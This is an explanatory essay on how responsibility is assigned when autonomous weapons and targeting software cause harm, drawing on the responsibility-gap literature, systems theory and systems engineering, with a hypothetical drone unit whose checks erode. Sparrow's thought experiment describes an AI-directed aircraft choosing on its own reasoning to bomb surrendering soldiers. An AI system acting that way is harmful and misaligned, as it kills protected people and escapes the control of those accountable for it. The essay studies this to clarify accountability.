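# Systems thinking and systems engineering in the analysis of human and machine responsibility in military systems

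## Why is it hard to say who is responsible for what a military machine does?

The systems approach to military responsibility treats a weapon as one part of a sociotechnical system, in which machines work together with people, organisations and rules. The people include those who design, supply, plan for, command and operate the weapon. The approach takes its vocabulary from systems theory, the general study of how organised wholes behave, and its practical methods from systems engineering, the discipline that specifies, designs, tests and manages a complex system over its whole life. Philosophers, lawyers and engineers use it when a machine that acts partly on its own has harmed the wrong people. Sometimes nobody seems to have had enough control over the machine to deserve blame, and sometimes so many people contributed that no single share looks large enough to matter.

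### Autonomous weapons and decision-support systems

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. The US Department of Defense uses nearly the same words in Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, but there is no internationally agreed definition, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). Diplomats in the United Nations expert group on these weapons have debated for two years whether the definition should include "identify" as well as "select" and "engage". They dropped the word in May 2025 and restored it that December, according to international lawyer Aurel Sari's *Target Selection by Machines* (Lieber Institute, 2026). In November 2026 states agreed to start drafting an international instrument on such weapons, as The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer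 robots'* (2026) reported.

The weapons are older than the debate about them. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists the Phalanx gun, the Navy's Aegis combat system, the Patriot air-defence system and Harpy-type munitions, all of which can attack under defined conditions without a person pulling the trigger for each shot. Users of Harpy, an Israeli anti-radar weapon, can launch it into an area without knowing where any target is. It circles, searches for radar signals, compares them with a stored library of hostile signatures and dives on a match, breaking off if the radar goes silent. People decide beforehand that hostile radars are lawful targets, assemble the library and set how close a match must be, but Sari points out that the particular radar Harpy hits depends on what it detects after launch.

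A decision-support system is software that proposes or ranks targets or actions for a person to consider. Israel's forces have used such systems in Gaza to list people and buildings as potential targets, and humans decide whether to strike them. Mitt Regan, a professor of jurisprudence at Georgetown, describes this practice in the Lieber Institute's *Military AI as Sociotechnical Systems* (2025) and reports the criticism that orders to strike many targets quickly left people too little time to weigh other evidence. Diplomats have concentrated on autonomous weapons, but Regan expects systems not classed as autonomous to pose greater risks over the next several years.

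Military writers often sort weapons by a person's role in the "loop" of finding, choosing and attacking a target. With a human in the loop, the weapon attacks only targets, or specific groups of targets, that a person has selected. A guided missile that steers itself to a chosen aircraft is one example. With a human on the loop, the weapon selects and attacks targets by itself while an operator watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, it selects and attacks them without further intervention. The US definition of an autonomous weapon, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), includes weapons with a human on the loop. US policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which can include judgment about when and where to use the weapon. It does not require a human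 in the loop, though many believe it does, a misconception that Horowitz (2025) set out to correct in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

The same hardware can move from one category to another. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius drone, which its maker, Anduril, has marketed as having an operator on the loop. According to a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive, an operator must still approve each attack, so policy as well as engineering had put a person back in the loop.

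However, being in the loop is a poor guide to responsibility. Someone whose only task is to press a button when a light comes on is in the loop, but may lack the information or the options to do anything else. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) use this example to argue that being in the loop is not enough to have control. They seek a standard of meaningful human control, which is human control good enough to keep people responsible for what a system does.

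### Four kinds of responsibility

"Responsible" has several meanings, and people arguing about military machines often switch between them. Suppose a weapon like Harpy destroys a civilian airport's radar and kills two people. An engineer at the company that supplied the signature library had entered the airport's radar as hostile and skipped a required check. A soldier loaded the library exactly as instructed and launched the weapon on orders.

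- The soldier has causal responsibility: having contributed to bringing an outcome about, with or without fault.
- The engineer has moral responsibility, which means being properly answerable, and open to praise or blame, for an action or outcome. The engineer knew what the check was for and could have done it.
- The officer who planned the mission had a role responsibility, a duty that comes with a position. In this case the duty was to find out which civilian radars were operating in the area.
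- The state whose forces launched the weapon may have legal responsibility, that is, be open to legal consequences such as paying compensation.

One person can bear several of these at once. In a chapter on civilian harm by teams of humans and AI, Kate Devitt of the University of Queensland takes the four from the 2023 Edinburgh Declaration on Responsibility for Responsible AI. The declaration adds a fifth, "virtue responsibility", for how trustworthy a person or organisation is.

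Moral blame has the most demanding conditions. On Devitt's account, a person is to blame only if their action was faulty and caused the harm or contributed significantly to it. The fault can be intentional, but it can also be recklessness, which is doing nothing to prevent harm one can foresee, or negligence, which is failing to consider probable harm. The person must also have understood the situation, been able to intervene and been free to decide. Someone with false information is not to blame unless they kept themselves ignorant. The soldier in the example launched the weapon but does not meet these conditions.

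Legal responsibility varies more. Some forms of civil liability require little more than a causal link, while criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven observe. A court could therefore order compensation for the airport's losses even if nobody met the conditions for a criminal conviction.

Responsibility can also refer to a duty before an event or to blame after it. The officer has a duty to look for civilian radars before the launch, even if the mission harms no one, whereas the question of who, if anyone, deserves blame for the two deaths arises only afterwards. Neglect of a duty is often the ground for blame, but an officer can do everything the post demands and people may still die, or can neglect the duty and by luck harm no one. An armed force can therefore assign duties in advance, but it cannot promise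 that someone will be to blame for any deaths that follow.

### The responsibility gap

A responsibility gap is a case in which a machine causes harm and no person can fairly be held responsible for it. The phrase comes from *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004), an article about learning machines in general, with examples ranging from office lifts to a robot dog. The article's argument has five steps.

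1. Justice allows us to hold people responsible only for what they control. Control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose freely among alternatives.
2. With an ordinary machine, the operating instructions settle who has control. If the machine behaves as specified, its operator answers for the result; if it does not, its manufacturer does. A person who burns down the house with a normal candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, responsibility falls on the maker.
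3. A machine that learns during operation changes the rules by which it acts. Its manufacturer can no longer predict its behaviour in a given situation, and its operator has no fixed specification to rely on.
4. Human supervision cannot always restore control, because some machines work too fast for a person to follow or have information that the person lacks.
5. For some machine actions, then, nobody has enough control, and it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible.

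The third step depends on how engineers build such machines. A neural network stores what it has learned as many numerical weights, which nobody can read as a list of facts or rules, so people can only test its behaviour from outside. In reinforcement learning, a system improves by trial and error, so mistakes are part of the method. Matthias imagines a Mars vehicle that learns from video images which ground is easy to cross and then drives into a hole. The operator on Earth did not command it to go there, and the programmer can say that the algorithm was appropriate and that the vehicle acted on experience it gathered on Mars.

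The argument is narrower than the phrase "responsibility gap" suggests. It concerns responsibility for a machine's particular action, and Matthias allows in a footnote that a manufacturer might still be held responsible for selling a learning lift without proper warnings. The argument also applies poorly to some weapons. The Congressional Research Service explains that Directive 3000.09 requires a covered weapon to be tested again if machine learning changes its operating state, so a weapon that freely rewrote its own behaviour in the field would violate US policy. Even when its weights are fixed, a trained network is still hard to interpret, and the problem of speed remains.

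In *Killer Robots*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007) imagines an aircraft, directed by sophisticated artificial intelligence, that bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their arms and signalled that they want to surrender. The aircraft has not malfunctioned or misidentified the soldiers. It has reasons for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, but they do not justify the killing. A human pilot who did this would face war crimes charges.

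Sparrow's first premise is that a war can be just only if someone can be held morally and legally responsible for the deaths in it. We owe this to enemies as a minimum of respect, and to their relatives, who are entitled to know who killed them and why. The rules of war also depend on it, since we cannot apply a ban on attacking civilians unless we can say whose decision it governs. A weapon is unethical to use if it typically leaves nobody to hold responsible, but occasional accidents for which nobody is to blame do not make it unethical.

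The remaining premises rule out the programmers, the commanding officer and the machine. The programmers may have warned the buyers that the weapon could choose wrong targets, and a machine with real autonomy can make choices that they neither predicted nor encouraged. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown children do. Sparrow thinks the commanding officer is not responsible either, because the officer does not control the choice once the weapon truly chooses its own targets. This differs from ordering artillery fire, where the officer accepts the risk that shells will land off target. To hold the machine responsible, we would have to be able to punish it, but punishment requires suffering, and no foreseeable machine can suffer in a way that would move us as human suffering does. Since none of the three can fairly be held responsible for the deaths, Sparrow concludes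 that using such weapons would be unethical.

Sparrow uses "autonomy" in a much stronger sense than Directive 3000.09 does. He means machines that act on something like their own beliefs and values and revise them through experience, and he says that existing fire-and-forget weapons raise no new ethical question. Harpy meets the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon, but people chose the kind of target and the signatures it looks for, so the comparison with artillery is still persuasive. Sparrow's conclusion therefore does not apply to every weapon called autonomous.

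The two arguments also lead to different advice. Matthias thinks society cannot do without learning machines and must change its moral practice and laws, whereas Sparrow would keep autonomous weapons out of war. One reply, Schulzke's *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, looks for a solution in the military chain of command.

It can be hard to say who is responsible even when a person makes the final decision. Sparrow describes fighter pilots whose computers turn radar data into icons marked friend or foe. If an icon is wrong, it is unclear whether the pilot who trusted it should bear the blame. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) raises the same concern about decision-support systems.

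### The problem of many hands

The problem of many hands arises when many people each contribute a little to one harm, so that no one's contribution seems enough to make that person responsible for the whole. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named it in 1980, in work on public officials. It can arise even when a machine neither learns nor acts autonomously. Each person may have full control over a small task but no control over how the tasks combine. *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, notes that the more complex a computer system is, the harder it becomes to assign responsibility after a failure.

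In 1988 the American warship USS *Vincennes*, while fighting small armed boats, shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's equipment correctly showed that the aircraft was climbing and sending a civilian signal, but crew members reported a descending aircraft with a military signal, and the captain authorised two missiles. Official investigators attributed the disaster to human error under stress. Later research, which Regan recounts, examined the software's design. The display gave the aircraft's altitude but not how fast it was changing, so operators had to work out the rate by comparing readings, in their heads or by hand, during a battle. A systems engineer had proposed displaying the rate, but the design did not include it. That omission helps explain the mistake about altitude but not the one about the signal, so the designers'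 choices only partly account for the deaths.

An inquiry limited to the operator and the weapon would have missed the design decision and would miss others like it. Designers choose which features of a person or object the software treats as signs of a target, and suppliers may know where their training data are sparse. Planners fix the area of an attack and the time allowed for it. Commanders decide how fast their staff must work and which risks to accept. By the time an operator sees a target on a screen, these people have determined much of what the operator can know and do.

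Operators still tend to get the blame. Devitt expects the public to punish them after an incident while those who create, deploy and maintain the decision systems face little accountability. Devitt draws on Neta Crawford, whose work on civilian deaths in war distinguishes genuine accidents from "systemic" harm caused by rules of engagement, standard procedures and training. Crawford argues that armed forces usually attribute disproportionate civilian deaths to the failings of a few individuals, which leaves the procedures unchanged and leads to more deaths.

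The systems approach first describes the operator, weapon, planners, designers, suppliers and commanders as one system. Engineers and military organisations then design that system, giving people duties at each stage from the decision to build a weapon to its retirement. When harm occurs, investigators trace causes and duties through the same system to find who contributed, who failed in a duty and who can fairly be asked to answer for the harm.

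## How does systems theory describe people and machines as one system?

Systems theory describes a system in terms of its parts, the relations between them and the wholes they form. A part can be a person, a machine, an organisation or a written rule. An investigator needs such common terms to describe an operator, a missile, a supply contract and a rule of engagement together. This scheme is what philosophers call an ontology, an account of what kinds of things exist and how they relate. Everyday talk about blame relies on a different, simple ontology, in which people act and use tools to do so.

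In *Coupling levels of abstraction in understanding meaningful human control of autonomous weapons*, the philosopher Steven Umbrello (2021) applies this ontology to military machines. He describes a system as a group of connected parts, living or artificial, that shape one another and change together. A change to one part can therefore alter other parts and the behaviour of the whole. The system's structure and purpose define it, and its surroundings affect it.

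Umbrello gives two reasons for choosing this ontology. First, it fits both the planning of operations and the design of a weapon, where he looks for human control, because each involves a network of people and technical systems. Second, systems engineering, which developed in the defence industry, derives from systems theory. His doctoral thesis, *Towards a Value Sensitive Design Framework for Attaining Meaningful Human Control* (Umbrello, 2021), calls systems thinking an engineering "Rosetta Stone", a common language for philosophers and weapons engineers. These are good practical reasons, but they do not show that the ontology helps to assign responsibility, because a vocabulary broad enough to describe ecosystems and families will fit almost any subject.

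### General systems theory and its axioms

The biologist Ludwig von Bertalanffy developed general systems theory in the middle of the twentieth century. He thought that organisms, societies and machines share some features simply because they are organised wholes, and that a general science could study those features. His book *General System Theory* (1968) includes a mathematical definition. Let Q₁, Q₂, …, Qₙ be measurements of the n parts of a system. Then

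dQ₁/dt = f₁(Q₁, Q₂, …, Qₙ)

and the same form holds for every other part. The left side is the rate at which the first part changes, and the right side shows that this rate depends on the state of all the parts. If each rate depended only on its own part, a scientist could study the parts one at a time and add up the results. In a system that method fails, because the behaviour of each part depends on what the others are doing. Nobody can write such equations for a military unit, but they state exactly what it means for parts to form a system.

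In 1954 Bertalanffy, the economist Kenneth Boulding, the mathematician Anatol Rapoport and the physiologist Ralph Gerard founded a society for this research. Under its bylaws, reproduced in *Systems Theory as the Foundation for Understanding Systems* (Adams, Hester and colleagues, 2014), the society aimed to find concepts and laws that hold in several fields, encourage theory in fields that had none, reduce duplicated work and help specialists communicate. The results disappointed many. The British systems scientist Peter Checkland wrote that the theory its founders envisaged "has certainly not emerged". *A Framework for Comparing Systems Theories* (Rasmussen, 2025) reports that the society's successor still has no agreed definition of a system. Of the thirteen theories it compares, one rests on more than fifty universal processes and another on four patterns of thought.

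Adams and colleagues tried to supply the missing foundation. They collected thirty propositions from many sciences and grouped them under seven axioms.

- The centrality axiom covers levels and control. Systems have a hierarchy of levels, with new properties appearing at higher ones, and controlling a system requires information about how it is performing.
- The contextual axiom holds that a system's surroundings enable it, limit it and give it meaning.
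- According to the goal axiom, systems pursue particular goals and need some means of reaching them.
- The operational axiom directs investigators to study a system in place, while it is working.
- The viability axiom holds that a system lasts only if something keeps certain key variables within limits, which requires noticing changes outside.
- The design axiom treats design as deliberate imbalance, because resources never satisfy every demand. The designers of a Boeing 747 had to trade cargo capacity against speed.
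- The information axiom holds that systems create, hold, pass on and alter information.

*Systems Theory for Complex System Governance* describes a later revision that lists a "purpose axiom" in place of the goal axiom.

Adams and colleagues define a system as anything that meets all seven of their axioms, so the axioms cannot turn out to be false as a law of physics can. An investigator can still ask whether a particular missile battery meets them. Adams and colleagues also expect the axioms to help predict how systems behave, but they call the theory "embryonic" and leave testing to practitioners. For now the axioms are most useful as a checklist. Investigators of the *Vincennes* disaster who applied the operational axiom, for example, would study how the crew used the display in battle. None of the seven axioms covers fault, duty or understanding, so an investigator who wants to blame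 someone must take those ideas from elsewhere.

### The sociotechnical tradition

General systems theory was meant to apply to anything from cells to economies. Research on systems that combine people with machinery began with a study of British coal mines, published in 1951 by Eric Trist and Ken Bamforth, a former miner, of London's Tavistock Institute. In older mines, small groups of men who had chosen one another did every task at their own stretch of coal. Mechanical cutters and conveyors let miners work one long coal face, and managers divided the job among three shifts. One shift cut the coal, the next moved the conveyor and extended the tunnels, and the last loaded the coal.

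The machinery worked, but output was disappointing. The work was divided among shifts, which left no group at the coalface in charge of the whole cycle. If the cutters left a bad face, the loaders could not finish. Trist and Bamforth found strain, absenteeism and a habit among the shifts of blaming one another. Later Tavistock studies found that crews who shared all the tasks did better with similar equipment. The researchers concluded that employers should design the work and the machinery together, since each affects how well the other performs.

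Handing a task to a machine changes the task left to the person, and it can create weaknesses that neither had before. For example, people find it hard to stay alert while they watch an automated process that seldom needs them. Some military planners still divide the work by listing what people do best and what machines do best. In *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, Ingvild Bode (2025) objects that such lists treat strengths and weaknesses as fixed. She finds this principle in a British concept note of 2018, and also quotes a US Army official who expects mixed formations to be "more capable than the sum of either the human or robotic elements".

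### A drone unit as a system

The purpose of a hypothetical drone unit is to keep enemy vehicles off a supply road without harming civilians. Its parts are a commander, an operator, a technician, two armed drones, a radio link, the unit's written rules and decision-support software that flags vehicles as probably military. These parts are related as follows. The commander sets the confidence level at which the software flags a vehicle. The operator examines images of each flagged vehicle and recommends whether to attack, and the commander approves or refuses. The technician maintains the drones and installs software updates.

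Suppose an analyst draws the system's boundary around the unit. Its environment is everything outside the boundary that affects it, such as the weather, civilian traffic, enemy jamming, orders from headquarters and the company that writes the software. The software is part of the unit and the unit is part of a battalion, so they form a hierarchy. The software has an error rate, but only the unit as a whole has a record of lawful or unlawful strikes.

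At first the software flags ten vehicles an hour. A careful check takes four minutes, so the operator has forty minutes of work in each hour. Then an enemy convoy goes undetected, and the commander lowers the confidence level required to flag a vehicle. The software now flags forty vehicles an hour, which would need 160 minutes of careful checking. The operator keeps up by spending at most ninety seconds on each vehicle. The commander sees more recommendations and more strikes, takes this for success, and lowers the required level again.

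The unit has begun to attack vehicles that nobody has properly examined. Its rules still require a check and an approval for every strike, and nobody decided to abandon them. This is emergent behaviour, meaning that it comes from the interaction of the software's setting, the operator's workload and the commander's reading of the results. Feedback, which is information about results that influences the next action, has made it worse. Reports of misidentified vehicles would have had the opposite effect on the commander, but the unit had no means of collecting them.

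Emergent behaviour can be foreseeable. Anyone who multiplied forty vehicles by four minutes could have foreseen the problem. A commander who says that the behaviour emerged from the system has described how it arose but has not explained why nobody did this calculation. Umbrello writes that systems engineers design the parts to work together so that emergent behaviour is beneficial. If that is their job, harmful emergent behaviour is a reason to examine their work as well as the commander's.

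Umbrello also borrows a distinction from general systems theory between active systems, which carry out processes, and passive systems, which have processes carried out on them. An autonomous weapon is passive when it is switched off and active once someone has started and deployed it. A larger system can contain both kinds. In the drone unit, a drone on the workbench is passive while the technician updates its software. The distinction helps track a weapon over time, but it is a poor guide to responsibility, because a faulty update is installed while the drone is passive, and a drone in flight is active but not answerable for anything.

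Systems theorists also use the term equifinality for reaching the same end by different routes. A bath with the tap running and the plug out is a simple example. If water enters at a constant rate a and leaves at a rate b times its depth Q, then dQ/dt = a − bQ, and the depth settles at a/b whether the bath began empty or full. In the drone unit, a strike on a civilian van could result from a rushed check, a faulty update or a jammed link that froze the image on the operator's screen. Investigators therefore cannot infer the cause from the outcome, and a commander who fixes one possible cause may leave the others in place.

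Umbrello uses the word more loosely. He writes that systems theory aims to "optimize equifinality", as if more of it were always better, but the drone unit would be safer with fewer routes to a wrongful strike. He cites the hydrologist Keith Beven for the idea, but Beven treats equifinality as a problem. Many different models can match the same river measurements, so a good match does not show which model is right. The thesis also describes a shared modelling language as increasing "the equifinality of the engineers", where the word seems to mean coordination. Umbrello probably means that a well-designed system should reach its intended goal under varied conditions, which engineers would call robustness. His argument about control does not depend on the term, so the loose usage mainly makes it less clear.

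### Who draws the boundary?

The analyst drew the system's boundary around the drone unit but could have drawn it elsewhere. Checkland distinguished two attitudes to this choice. Hard systems thinkers assume that the world contains systems, which engineers can identify and improve once they know the objective. Soft systems thinkers see the world as complicated and disputed, and use the idea of a system to organise their inquiry into it. A soft systems analyst might model the drone unit as a way to block a road, then as a way to keep soldiers out of danger, and compare both models with what the unit does. Civilian drivers matter to both models, but a measure of success based only on soldiers' safety would leave them out.

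The engineer David Blockley goes further in *Five axioms for systems thinking*, defining a system as a set of models that people create for their own reasons. In second-order cybernetics, a branch of the study of control that includes the observer in what is studied, a system's boundary likewise depends on who is observing. Rasmussen accepts that people see the world differently but still wants systems science to rest on regularities in nature.

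Umbrello's term "ontology" suggests that systems exist whether or not anyone describes them, while his "levels of abstraction" are points of view from which someone describes them. For questions of responsibility, it is safer to treat the system's boundary as a choice and what happens inside it as fact. Analysts can decide whether to include the software company based on what they want to know, but their point of view does not affect whether the commander's new setting quadrupled the operator's workload.

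The choice of system boundary can decide who comes under scrutiny. The Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control Anyway* describes a strike by an autonomous weapon that kills six noncombatants. The public asks whether the operator had meaningful human control. The article calls this the wrong question because it leaves out the weapon's designers and the campaign planner who authorised its use in that environment. An armed force that investigates its own strike has an interest in drawing the boundary narrowly, as does a supplier that wants to stay outside it. One safeguard is to state the boundary openly, then widen it and see whether the explanation changes.

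The anthropologist Lucy Suchman widens the system much further in *Il/legal War*, her chapter in Bächle and Bareis's *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons* (2025). She asks what meaningful human control would mean if it covered military institutions as well as their weapons. The relevant humans would then include everyone in whose name a state fights, and control would require "democratic governance" of the decision to go to war.

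Suchman's main example is the invasion of Iraq in 2003. Katharine Gun, a translator at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, leaked an American request for help in monitoring United Nations delegates, whose support Washington wanted for the war. Gun hoped the leak might stop Britain from joining, but the invasion went ahead despite protests around the world. In systems terms, Gun gave the public information it needed to control its government, but the public had no effective way to act on it.

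If the system's boundary includes elected governments and their voters, a drone unit could identify every target correctly and still lack meaningful human control, because the war was illegal or the public had no real say in starting it. This boundary includes decisions that an inquiry into a single strike would never cover. It also adds millions of people, each with a tiny influence on any particular strike, which worsens the problem of many hands for anyone apportioning blame. Suchman's boundary is better suited to duties that arise before a war, such as a government's duty to give honest grounds for fighting.

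Her argument also challenges the systems approach itself. She cites historians who describe a "closed world" of military thought, in which systems engineering promised rational control over war, and she considers this image of war part of the problem. A diagram that includes only the armed forces can make a war look well governed even when the decision to fight it was not.

### Does the network make machines into agents?

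The definition of a system does not require every element to be an agent, even when people and machines appear in one diagram. *Systems Theory Terms* quotes a common definition by the management theorist Russell Ackoff, under which each element must affect the whole and be open to influence from at least one other, so the battery in a drone's radio counts as an element.

Actor-network theory, which Bruno Latour, Michel Callon and John Law developed in the 1980s, goes further and calls any participant an "actant". Bode quotes a definition of the term as "whoever or whatever takes part in the process". Latour's best-known example is a person with a gun. The gun makes new actions possible and may change what the person wants to do, so Latour held that neither people nor guns kill alone and that the participants share responsibility for the killing. This is convincing if it means causal responsibility.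 The drone unit's software changes what the operator does next, and an account of the strike that left it out would be incomplete, but it does not follow that anyone could fairly blame the software.

Other scholars prefer to speak of human-machine assemblages, groupings whose members and relations keep changing. The term draws attention to changes that a fixed diagram can leave out. Operators invent workarounds, and engineers retrain software on data from its users, so after a year the unit may work quite differently from the one its designers tested. To assign responsibility, though, an investigator still needs to establish how the unit was arranged at the time of the strike, because otherwise no one can say who could have changed it.

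Bode's term is distributed agency. She understands agency as the capacity to make choices and act, and argues that when soldiers work with AI, this capacity arises from their interaction and can't be understood by studying the person and the machine separately. She places practices on a spectrum, with more room for human agency at one end and more for machine agency at the other. She wants armed forces to map where their practices lie and decide which are acceptable. Greater machine agency may matter less in processing data than in nominating targets.

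Bode warns against treating machine agency as separate from people, since people design the software and label the data it learns from, yet her spectrum has machine agency at one end, which creates some tension. The spectrum makes better sense as a measure of how much room a practice leaves people to decide. In the drone unit, the time to decide on each vehicle fell from as much as six minutes to ninety seconds, while the operator's formal role stayed the same. On this reading, distributed agency describes a loss of human control without implying that the software gained a mind.

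Suchman takes a similar position on autonomy, which she regards as a capacity that particular arrangements of people and technologies make possible. She would therefore ask what chance an arrangement gives people to act responsibly and to answer for what they do. For the drone unit, the answer would depend on how much time people had for each check and whether anyone could report a mistaken strike.

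Umbrello calls the military a "supraindividual agent", an organisation that acts as a single agent. Its members coordinate their behaviour, as a thermostat and a boiler do, but under Devitt's conditions a morally responsible agent must also understand the situation and be free to decide. The seven axioms cannot establish whether an army or a machine meets those conditions.

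## How does systems engineering put this view into practice?

An analyst can use systems theory to explain why a drone unit struck vehicles that nobody had properly examined. Preventing such a strike is work for systems engineers, who must decide beforehand how many vehicles an operator can check in an hour, build the software around that number, test the result and monitor it in service. Umbrello calls their discipline the "practical and managerial implementation" of systems thinking, and holds that it derives from systems theory and began in the defence industry. The field's history supports the word "managerial" but complicates the rest of this account.

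### From telephone networks to missiles

Engineers treated technologies as connected wholes long before anyone proposed a general theory of systems. In *Bodies, Ideas, and Dynamics* (2002), the historian David Mindell traces this approach to nineteenth-century railways and to Thomas Edison, who planned generators, transmission lines and light bulbs together. According to INCOSE, the field's professional body, the term "systems engineering" came from Bell Telephone Laboratories in the early 1940s, and the first attempt to teach the subject was in 1950. Bertalanffy and his colleagues founded their society four years later. Mindell finds that systems thinking spread from engineering into other disciplines after the Second World War, which is nearly the reverse of Umbrello's account.

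Systems theory is only one of the field's foundations. Watson's *Engineering Elegant Systems* (2018), a set of principles from NASA, lists it as one of eight mathematical bases, alongside control theory, information theory and statistics. An engineer can therefore use the field's methods without accepting Umbrello's ontology.

Military projects turned the practice into a formal discipline. In the 1950s the SAGE air-defence network linked radar stations to digital computers and command posts across North America. For Atlas, an intercontinental missile, the Air Force hired a company founded by Simon Ramo and Dean Wooldridge to coordinate the contractors. Ramo described the job as joining "apparatus and people" into one whole, so the system included people from the start.

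To build missiles quickly, the Air Force developed, tested and manufactured them at the same time. Johnson (2002) writes in *The United States Air Force and the Culture of Innovation* that this sped up the work but removed some necessary checks, and that test failures and cost overruns followed. Some missiles failed more than half the time, and by 1959 Congress was asking why. Engineers responded with stricter testing and formal control of every design change. Johnson explains in *The Secret of Apollo* that organisations traced each part from factory to flight. Inspectors watched and documented manufacturing, and they reported through their own channels so that contractors and officials could not easily pressure them.

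These records matter most for questions of responsibility. The people who introduced them wanted reliable missiles at a predictable cost, but a file that shows why a valve failed may also show who approved the valve.

### The life cycle, step by step

The current international standard for this work is ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2023), usually known by its number, 15288. It covers a system's life cycle from the first idea to retirement and describes thirty processes, fourteen of them technical. It does not fix their order, and engineers usually repeat them several times. The main ones in a weapons programme are as follows.

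1. **Stakeholder needs.** Engineers find out what people need from the system. The standard counts as stakeholders not only buyers and users but also anyone the system affects for good or ill, including people whose interests oppose it.
2. **Requirements.** They turn each need into a statement, with its conditions and limits, that somebody can test.
3. **Architecture.** They choose the main parts and the connections between them. Records of the options they compared can later show why they rejected one. Such a record might explain why the display on the *Vincennes* did not show how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing.
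4. **Allocation.** They assign each function to a person, to software or to hardware.
5. **Integration.** They join the parts, which is when mismatches appear. When German and Italian engineers first connected their sections of the Europa rocket in the 1960s, the connecting rings had different diameters.
6. **Verification.** Testers check whether the system meets its requirements.
7. **Validation.** They check whether it meets the original need when real users operate it. A system can pass verification and fail here, because the requirements may have been wrong.
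8. **Operation and retirement.** The users report incidents, engineers control changes, and eventually the owner replaces or disposes of the system.

Throughout a project, engineers keep baselines, which are formally approved versions of the design fixed at a particular date. Anyone who wants to change a baseline must apply to do so. An independent auditor can compare what the organisation approved with what it built.

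A large programme produces thousands of requirements, and engineers need a way to connect them. Many use SysML, a modelling language in which diagrams represent a system's parts, behaviour and requirements. Its links have defined meanings. A part can "satisfy" a requirement, a test can "verify" it, and one requirement can derive from another. An engineer who wants to replace a radio can follow the links to every requirement that depends on it and every test to repeat. Engineers call this traceability. The Object Management Group, which maintains SysML, adopted a second version in 2025 that lets engineers write models as text as well as draw them.

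The same links can guide an investigator, but they record only what an engineer believed. If someone marks a radio as satisfying a requirement it does not meet, the diagram will look complete even though it is wrong.

### Turning a moral demand into a requirement

The standard gives customer satisfaction as the ultimate goal. But a weapon's customer is an armed force, and the people with the most to lose from its mistakes are not customers. To address this, Umbrello proposes value sensitive design, a method for building moral values into a technology from the beginning. The design researcher Batya Friedman and her colleagues developed it from the 1990s onwards. Designers who use it ask whom the technology will affect and which values are at stake, study how those people live and work, and examine which technical features support or obstruct the values. One application Umbrello lists is the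 engineer Mary Cummings's 2006 work on an interface for supervising cruise missiles.

Designers make a moral demand more specific in stages. "Protect civilians" is a value, and no one can test it directly. Designers derive a norm from it, such as "an operator must be able to call off an attack if civilians appear". They then turn the norm into a numerical requirement, perhaps that the weapon must turn away within six seconds.

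Most of the moral difficulty is in the last step. A missile that must remain easy to divert may have to fly more slowly, and so miss more of the vehicles it is meant to stop. Whoever settles on six seconds is weighing civilian lives against military success, and a method for collecting people's values does not determine the right balance. Umbrello and Ibo van de Poel distinguish values that a design should promote from values that it must respect. The distinction helps if designers treat the second group as limits on the first, but they still have to decide how strict the limits are.

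Consultation is also harder in war. Umbrello's main example is UrbanSim, a program that simulates how cities grow. Its developers designed it around the values of the people it would affect, and planners now use it in several countries, which he takes as evidence for the method. Weapon designers cannot meet with civilians on a supply road in enemy territory the way planners can meet with a city's residents, so they would have to rely on substitutes, such as aid workers, military lawyers and investigations of earlier strikes. The aid workers and lawyers may know a great deal about the danger, but the civilians did not choose them as representatives.

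### Designing for the operator

Under the standard, an operator can count as an element of the system, together with their knowledge, skills and procedures. Human systems integration is the discipline that deals with this element. Its specialists work out how many people a system needs, whom to recruit, how to train them, what their screens should display and how to keep them safe. These specialists should join a programme before the architecture is fixed, because after that the only way to help an overloaded operator may be more training.

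Their work overlaps with function allocation. The psychologist Paul Fitts studied it around 1950, and the lists of human and machine strengths that Bode criticises descend from his work. Designers can use such a list for a first draft, but then they need to check the whole job. A person may be better than software at recognising a surrendering soldier, but only when the image is clear and there is time to look. An engineer who gives this task to a person should therefore also give them a clear image, enough time and the authority to act, because otherwise the operator has a duty that nobody could carry out.

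Johnson suggests that operator errors are probably better classed as errors in the design of the connection between human and machine. This goes too far as a general rule about blame, since an operator can ignore a clear warning. It is more useful as an instruction to investigators to examine the display before they judge the operator. Finding out how operators behave once they rely on a machine requires experiments.

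### One requirement, from need to owner

Suppose the drone unit will receive missiles that an operator can steer away after launch. Experienced operators tell the engineers that people sometimes walk into view while a missile is in flight. The engineers record the need to abort an attack in time and write a requirement that the operator and equipment together turn the missile away within six seconds of a person coming into view near the target. They divide the six seconds among four parts of the response.

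| Part of the response | Limit | Owner | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The camera's image reaches the screen | 0.5 seconds | Video supplier | Laboratory test, then test flight |
| The operator notices the person and presses "abort" | 3 seconds | Human factors lead | Trials with ordinary operators |
| The command reaches the missile | 0.5 seconds | Radio supplier | Test under jamming |
| The missile turns away | 2 seconds | Missile supplier | Test flight |

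The programme's chief engineer is responsible for the total. In the trials each operator watches one drone, so the approved baseline limits operators to one drone each, and the system passes.

A year later the unit is short of operators, and its headquarters asks permission for each one to watch two drones. The application must list the requirements that the change affects. The human factors lead writes "none" without running a new trial, and the chief engineer signs. Some weeks later a cyclist comes into view seven seconds before impact. The operator is looking at the other drone's images and presses "abort" too late, and the missile kills the cyclist.

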